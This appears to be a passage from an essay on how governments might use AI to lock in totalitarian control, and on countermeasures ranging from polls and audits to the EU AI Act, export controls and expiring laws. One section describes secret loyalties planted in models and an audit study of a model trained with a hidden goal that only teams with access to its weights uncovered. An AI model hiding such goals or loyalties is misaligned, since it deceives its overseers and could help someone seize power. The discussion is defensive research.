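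Human rulers may also lose interest in their own ideology. Caplan, writing on the economics website Econlib (2010), blames the fall of the Soviet Union on half-hearted communists of Gorbachev's generation who were not ruthless enough to keep power. He thinks Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have killed a few million people and remained in charge. This is a guess about one case, and it leaves out the Soviet economy, but Caplan does identify the next set of leaders as people whom propaganda has to convince and often doesn't. They travel, read secret reports and know better than anyone which official claims are false.

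A ruler who never died would not need successors, but his own values could still change. Finnveden and his co-authors list age, physical condition, social pressure and new arguments among the things that change people's values. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might reflect on his values or give up power, but thinks reflection is less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing view. A ruler could modify himself so that his preferences stayed the same, but then he could not correct a mistake in them. Carvalho quotes Edmund Burke's 1790 warning that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself.

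Competition between states makes it risky for a government to protect its values by banning new ideas, because it could fall behind a neighbour that welcomes them. While Japan was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it.

In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan describes a resulting dilemma. A totalitarian state lasts only if its future leaders remain believers, but to keep up with freer rivals, it has to let some of them see how people live elsewhere, which may destroy their faith. The effect on ordinary citizens is less certain, since Western television seems to have made young East Germans more content with their government. But Caplan's argument requires only that a few influential people lose their faith. He concludes that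 the greatest political danger is a move towards world government, because it would leave no freer country to look at.

80,000 Hours likewise argues that a stable totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. MacAskill thinks a regime might manage without world domination if defence became permanently much easier than attack, because every country could then hold what it had. Past periods when defence was easier, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when someone invented a better weapon. He argues that this might stop happening once people had invented everything important. Even then, strong defences would keep out armies more reliably than news, and a regime would have to keep out both for its people's beliefs to last.

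In his book, MacAskill favours some limits on competition between countries, to give humanity time to reflect before any set of values wins. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to impose those limits could lock in its own values for everyone, and might do so sooner than competition would.

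## What could prevent it, and what evidence is there that it works?

In Dorota's country one party runs the television, the schools and the chatbots. Nobody there can pass a law against propaganda or start a rival AI company. Anyone who wants to help her has to get information past the government or show her what her neighbours really think. Countries whose governments don't yet control information have more options, but most of those options stop working once a government gains that control.

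| Countermeasure | Can it work where the government already controls information? | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention tools, foreign broadcasts, uncensored AI models | Partly | Foreign funders, and citizens willing to take the risk |
| Publishing people's real opinions | Partly, if the results can get in | Pollsters and the people they question |
| Competing AI providers and audits | Hardly | Legislators and AI companies |
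| Legal limits on propaganda and manipulation | No | The government itself, and courts that can overrule it |
| Warnings and labels | Only if someone independent can deliver them | Schools, platforms or legislators |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, from outside | The few countries that make chips and the machines for making them |
| An international taboo | Yes, from outside | Many governments, probably including some autocracies |
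| Laws that expire | No, if the ruler can ignore them | Legislators, or the parties to a treaty |

### Getting news into a closed country

Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to foreign news, but the students' opinions hardly changed until the researchers also used paid quizzes to encourage them to read it. An organisation that pays only for circumvention tools is therefore likely to achieve little. But running paid quizzes for millions of people in China would be difficult, and accepting a foreign government's money to read a foreign newspaper would be riskier than taking part in a university study.

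A funder might do better to offer people something they already want, as Instagram did for the users who evaded the firewall to get their photographs back. Nobody seems to have tested whether a funder could deliberately get people to evade the firewall this way.

Foreign broadcasts don't require people to install anything, but NTV in Russia and West German television in East Germany had opposite effects, which suggests that the results are hard to predict. A foreign station that airs game shows may attract many viewers and make them happier, while one that broadcasts only news may attract few.

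An uncensored AI model on a laptop works without an internet connection, so the government can't see the questions. But it has no information about events after its training, so Dorota could use it to learn about a massacre in 1989 but not about yesterday's strike. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill also suggests building tools for communication and planning that would withstand AI surveillance and censorship. He says he hasn't examined his proposals deeply and expects many of them to prove misguided or even harmful.

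Other tools are meant to make dissent safer. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues propose software that scrambles faces in real time or disguises internet traffic. This could lower people's thresholds for protesting without changing their private preferences. They warn that such tools can fail when the surveillance software changes, and that platforms may ban them. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether the tools would help.

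### Telling people what their neighbours think

The evidence is better for correcting people's beliefs about what others think. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few married women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether they did.

Researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and surveyed them in groups of 30, each drawn from a single neighbourhood. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their group had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

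Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number. At the end, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. About 32% of the men who learned the true number chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men:

- About 16% of the wives of men who had heard the true number had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others.
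- About 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%.
- The study was too small to detect whether more of the women had found work.
- The men who had heard the true number still gave higher estimates of their neighbours' support.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women looking for work a choice between telephoning people from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

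One true statistic changed behaviour for months, longer than the effects lasted in most of the chatbot experiments. But most of these men already agreed, so they didn't need persuading. A list experiment found almost the same level of support as the direct question, so they don't seem to have been answering out of politeness. They probably misjudged other men's views because few of them discussed the subject. Men who often talked about it with friends and relatives judged others' views fairly accurately.

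*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* later found that students at a university in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's employment, but the pattern was very different for questions about how that employment affects the family.

This research posed no danger to the Saudi government, and one of the government's own funds paid for part of it. But few autocrats would fund research that told citizens how many of their neighbours dislike the ruler.

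Buckley and colleagues came closer to that in their Russian experiments. Two groups read the same poll figure for Vladimir Putin's support, about two-thirds in most of the surveys. Support for him fell by 6 to 11 percentage points when the researchers described the figure as lower than in recent years. Describing it as a strong and stable majority had no detectable effect, perhaps because most Russians already assumed he was popular. A ruler may therefore lose more from news that his support is falling than he gains from news that it is strong. But if he really is popular, an honest poll will mostly confirm it.

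Even people who learn that others share their discontent may not act on it. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,200 students in Hong Kong before an annual march against the Chinese Communist Party's rule. A week before the march, they asked the students whether they planned to go and how many classmates they thought would. The day before, they told some of the students how many classmates were planning to go.

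Contrary to Kuran's theory, students who learned that the march would be bigger than they had expected were less likely to join, while those who learned that it would be smaller were more likely to. Some may have felt that a large march would succeed without them, and some may have feared that it would provoke a crackdown.

Cantoni and colleagues don't think this would happen everywhere. Hong Kong's protests were part of a long movement, and at the time its government still protected the right to assemble. In a single protest that will either remove a dictator or end in defeat, people may be more willing to join if they expect many others to, as Kuran predicts. Nobody could safely run the same experiment under such a dictator, so we don't know whether publishing private opinion there would start a cascade.

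Someone also has to find out what people think. According to *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), researchers regularly run surveys on sensitive subjects in autocracies, and the research group GAMAAN asks Iranians what political system they would prefer and whether they support protesters. Foreign broadcasters could publicise the results. But the errors in the Russian list experiments were large enough to make a popular ruler look weak, and a government that exposed such a mistake could discredit later polls.

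### Competing providers and audits

Where people can still choose their sources, competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one company to shape opinion, because users can compare answers. But no experiment seems to have compared a country's opinions under one AI provider with its opinions under several. Competition would also help less if every company wanted contracts from the same government.

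MacAskill also wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers, and more than one branch of government to oversee its use. These measures are meant to protect against coups rather than propaganda. He worries that a small group could gain exclusive access to AI that can plan a coup, or that someone could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it can help a particular person take power.

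Auditors can test for political slant by asking a model many questions, as they have done with Chinese models. A secret loyalty is harder to find, because a well-designed one would never show up in ordinary answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Outside auditors would therefore need that kind of access, which a company can refuse and a government with its own model almost certainly would.

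### Limits on government propaganda

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls domestic mass propaganda with AI a "bright red line" that democracies must not cross. He supports new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to guard against government abuses of AI. He also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to use their products to spread propaganda in their own favour.

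The United States already has a limited safeguard, a ban on agencies spending money on propaganda that Congress hasn't authorised. In 2015 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban. The agency had written a message about its water policy for supporters to post on their own accounts, and the message didn't identify the agency as its author. With AI, an agency could give each supporter a different message, which would be harder for an auditor to spot.

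A rule like this works only if the government lets someone enforce it, and a leader who wanted permanent rule would have good reason to replace the auditors first. Barez and colleagues give examples of failures in democracies, such as secret systems that scored Dutch welfare claimants and American air travellers. Legislators learned about these systems only after leaks.

### The European ban on manipulation

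The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law against manipulation by AI. Its ban on AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company did not intend these effects.

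Suppose a ministry runs a chatbot that argues for its immigration policy. If the chatbot identifies its operator and gives only accurate information, the ban doesn't apply, even if it appeals to emotions. If it deceives people, a regulator still has to show significant financial, physical or psychological harm, and a changed vote may not count as such harm. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing harm of this kind.

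A ban on manipulative techniques also wouldn't stop chatbots from providing a lot of information, the method that worked best in Hackenburg's experiments, so a government could obey the law and lose little of its influence.

The EU's AI Act is much stronger against a company that deceives its customers than against a government that misleads its citizens. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* put the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether regulators can fine its own public bodies, and the guidelines tell regulators to interpret the bans narrowly. Barez and colleagues add that the Act has an exemption for national security, whose limits are open to dispute.

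Enforcement of the EU's AI Act is at an early stage. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their regulators' contact point would be, although the deadline was August 2025, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. In June 2026 the European Parliament's announcement *AI Act* (2026) reported a vote to postpone some of the law's other obligations while keeping its main provisions. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that its first test concerned incidents at AI laboratories.

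### What AI companies tell their models

AI companies have also written their own rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) tells the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses, and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this check unless it refuses too. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) allows models to write general political persuasion but not content meant to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups.

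If models reliably followed such rules, they might refuse orders from a ruler who depended on them, as soldiers sometimes do. DiResta's report on Iran's use of Claude shows that the rules have not yet stopped propagandists from using models. Much of their work looks like ordinary writing, so a model may not detect its purpose.

The companies can also change their rules, and Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. A government can avoid the rules by training an open-weight model itself.

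### Warnings and labels

People can also learn to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Researchers call this inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened example of a trick so that they can resist the real thing. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about common manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*). Within a day of seeing them, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques than people who hadn't.

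In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues tested an online game that teaches players how fake news works. Its effect lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but largely disappeared within two months when they didn't. Learning to recognise tricks also doesn't necessarily help people resist a political argument, especially one that consists of facts. Orchinik and Rand's short warning is more encouraging because it made an AI less persuasive, but people received it just before the conversation.

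Amodei doubts that people could resist propaganda from very powerful AI without comparably powerful AI to defend them. Experiments so far have tested warnings only against current models, so they can't show whether he is right.

Labeling messages as AI-written seems to be less effective. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read policy messages written by AI. Telling people that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive, although most of them believed the label.

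Labels might still work against astroturfing, because a thousand comments praising the president are evidence of his popularity only if a thousand people wrote them, whereas an argument can be good whoever wrote it. EU rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and companies to label deepfakes. As Gao explains, AI-generated content must also carry a hidden mark that software can detect. But a propaganda office can use a model that adds no mark, and if people come to expect labels, they may trust unlabelled fakes more.

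### When protection becomes control

All these rules depend on who decides what counts as manipulation. Under the EU's guidelines, the ban on subliminal techniques covers influence on people's values and opinions as well as their decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this criterion highly subjective. A government with a broader law could describe an opposition campaign as manipulation and its own as public information.

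Education has the same problem. A one-party state could teach children to recognise "foreign manipulation", and they might then distrust the outside news that would have informed them. Chatbots that reduce false beliefs could also be used to talk people out of true ones. Even the Saudi method depends on accurate polling, since a government could invent a poll in which everyone supports it.

This objection applies most strongly to rules that forbid anyone to post "manipulative" content, because they give officials power over everyone else. It applies much less to a rule that forbids ministries to post under false names, which restricts officials themselves. It also applies much less to circumvention tools, rival AI providers and independent polls, which give people more sources without letting an official remove any. The EU's ban is in between. Its strict conditions make it weak against propaganda,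 but also hard to use against a citizen who argues for an unpopular cause.

Relying only on the safer measures has drawbacks. More sources won't help people who don't look at them, as in Beijing, and an open society has to let a hostile state's supporters speak. But a mistake about one of these measures mostly wastes money, while a government given too much power over opinion may use it to stop anyone from taking that power back.

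### Chips and an international taboo

Amodei thinks the most important step may be to stop selling China data centres, advanced chips and the machines that make those chips. He writes that chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and that China is several years behind the United States in producing the best ones in quantity. He expects the decisive period will probably fall within those years, and a lead would let democracies defend themselves and contain autocracies. Supporters of sales argue that America wins if the world builds on American technology. Amodei disagrees, and compares this to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

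Export controls would do little to stop governments from using AI to persuade people, because small models can already do this and larger ones are only modestly better at it. The case for export controls is stronger for the other uses of AI that Amodei fears, such as drones and mass surveillance, which could keep a government in power regardless of what its people believed.

The controls also protect other countries more than they protect people in China. Amodei accepts that even if no power could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population. His company competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit from the controls. He may still be right, but his interest is a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

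MacAskill includes targeted export controls in his list, but warns that such measures could contribute to an arms race. He also worries that a democracy that won such a race and dominated the world could become an autocracy once governments no longer needed human workers or soldiers. He would rather see several countries develop AGI together, or democratic allies build up their own share of the chip industry. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control essential parts of the supply chain, so the United States can't make export controls work without cooperation from some of them.

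Amodei also proposes an international taboo. Democracies would first renounce the worst uses of AI themselves, then press for a norm under which using powerful AI for large-scale propaganda could in some cases count as a crime against humanity. He recognises that the political mood is against international cooperation.

A taboo works only if most governments can recognise when it has been broken. That could be hard here, because every government tries to persuade its citizens, and a propaganda chatbot may look much like one that explains the tax system. Outsiders could audit a chatbot's answers, but proving what it told millions of people in private would be much harder. A ruler who expected to stay in power forever would also have little reason to fear a trial. The taboo might have more effect on engineers, companies and smaller states, because they depend on foreign customers and may one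 day face a court.

### Laws that expire

People will sometimes make bad decisions, and the remaining proposals are meant to keep those decisions from becoming permanent. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people vote to renew them. If AI makes society change much faster, the period could be measured in computation instead of years.

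He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years.

MacAskill's best example of a temporary agreement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with an interim agreement, started negotiating a permanent one five years later, and brought that into effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This shows that governments will sometimes agree to an expiry date, but Intelsat did not involve a ruler trying to stay in power or a government shaping its citizens' beliefs.

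Legislators can also renew a law out of habit. The US Congress passed a surveillance power, Section 702, in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each deadline forced a debate that probably would not have happened otherwise, and in 2024 Congress renewed it for only two years.

This method is especially weak when a government has already shaped its citizens' beliefs. If it has spent 20 years teaching people to love it, they will probably vote to renew its powers. The deadline helps only if some of them still disagree and can say so. It would be more useful when a country first lets AI teach its children or guard its institutions, because opponents would still be around at the first renewal.

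MacAskill also wants governments to delay irreversible decisions, such as who owns resources in space. Delay is difficult when rivals fear each other, since a country that waits may lose to one that doesn't. He sees some hope because the leaders of both the United States and China already hold power and have reason to fear changes fast enough to threaten it. They could begin with small promises that each can check, such as a yearly limit on new power stations, and stop if the other side cheats. The desire to stay in power that leads an autocrat to censor the news might also lead him to keep such a promise.
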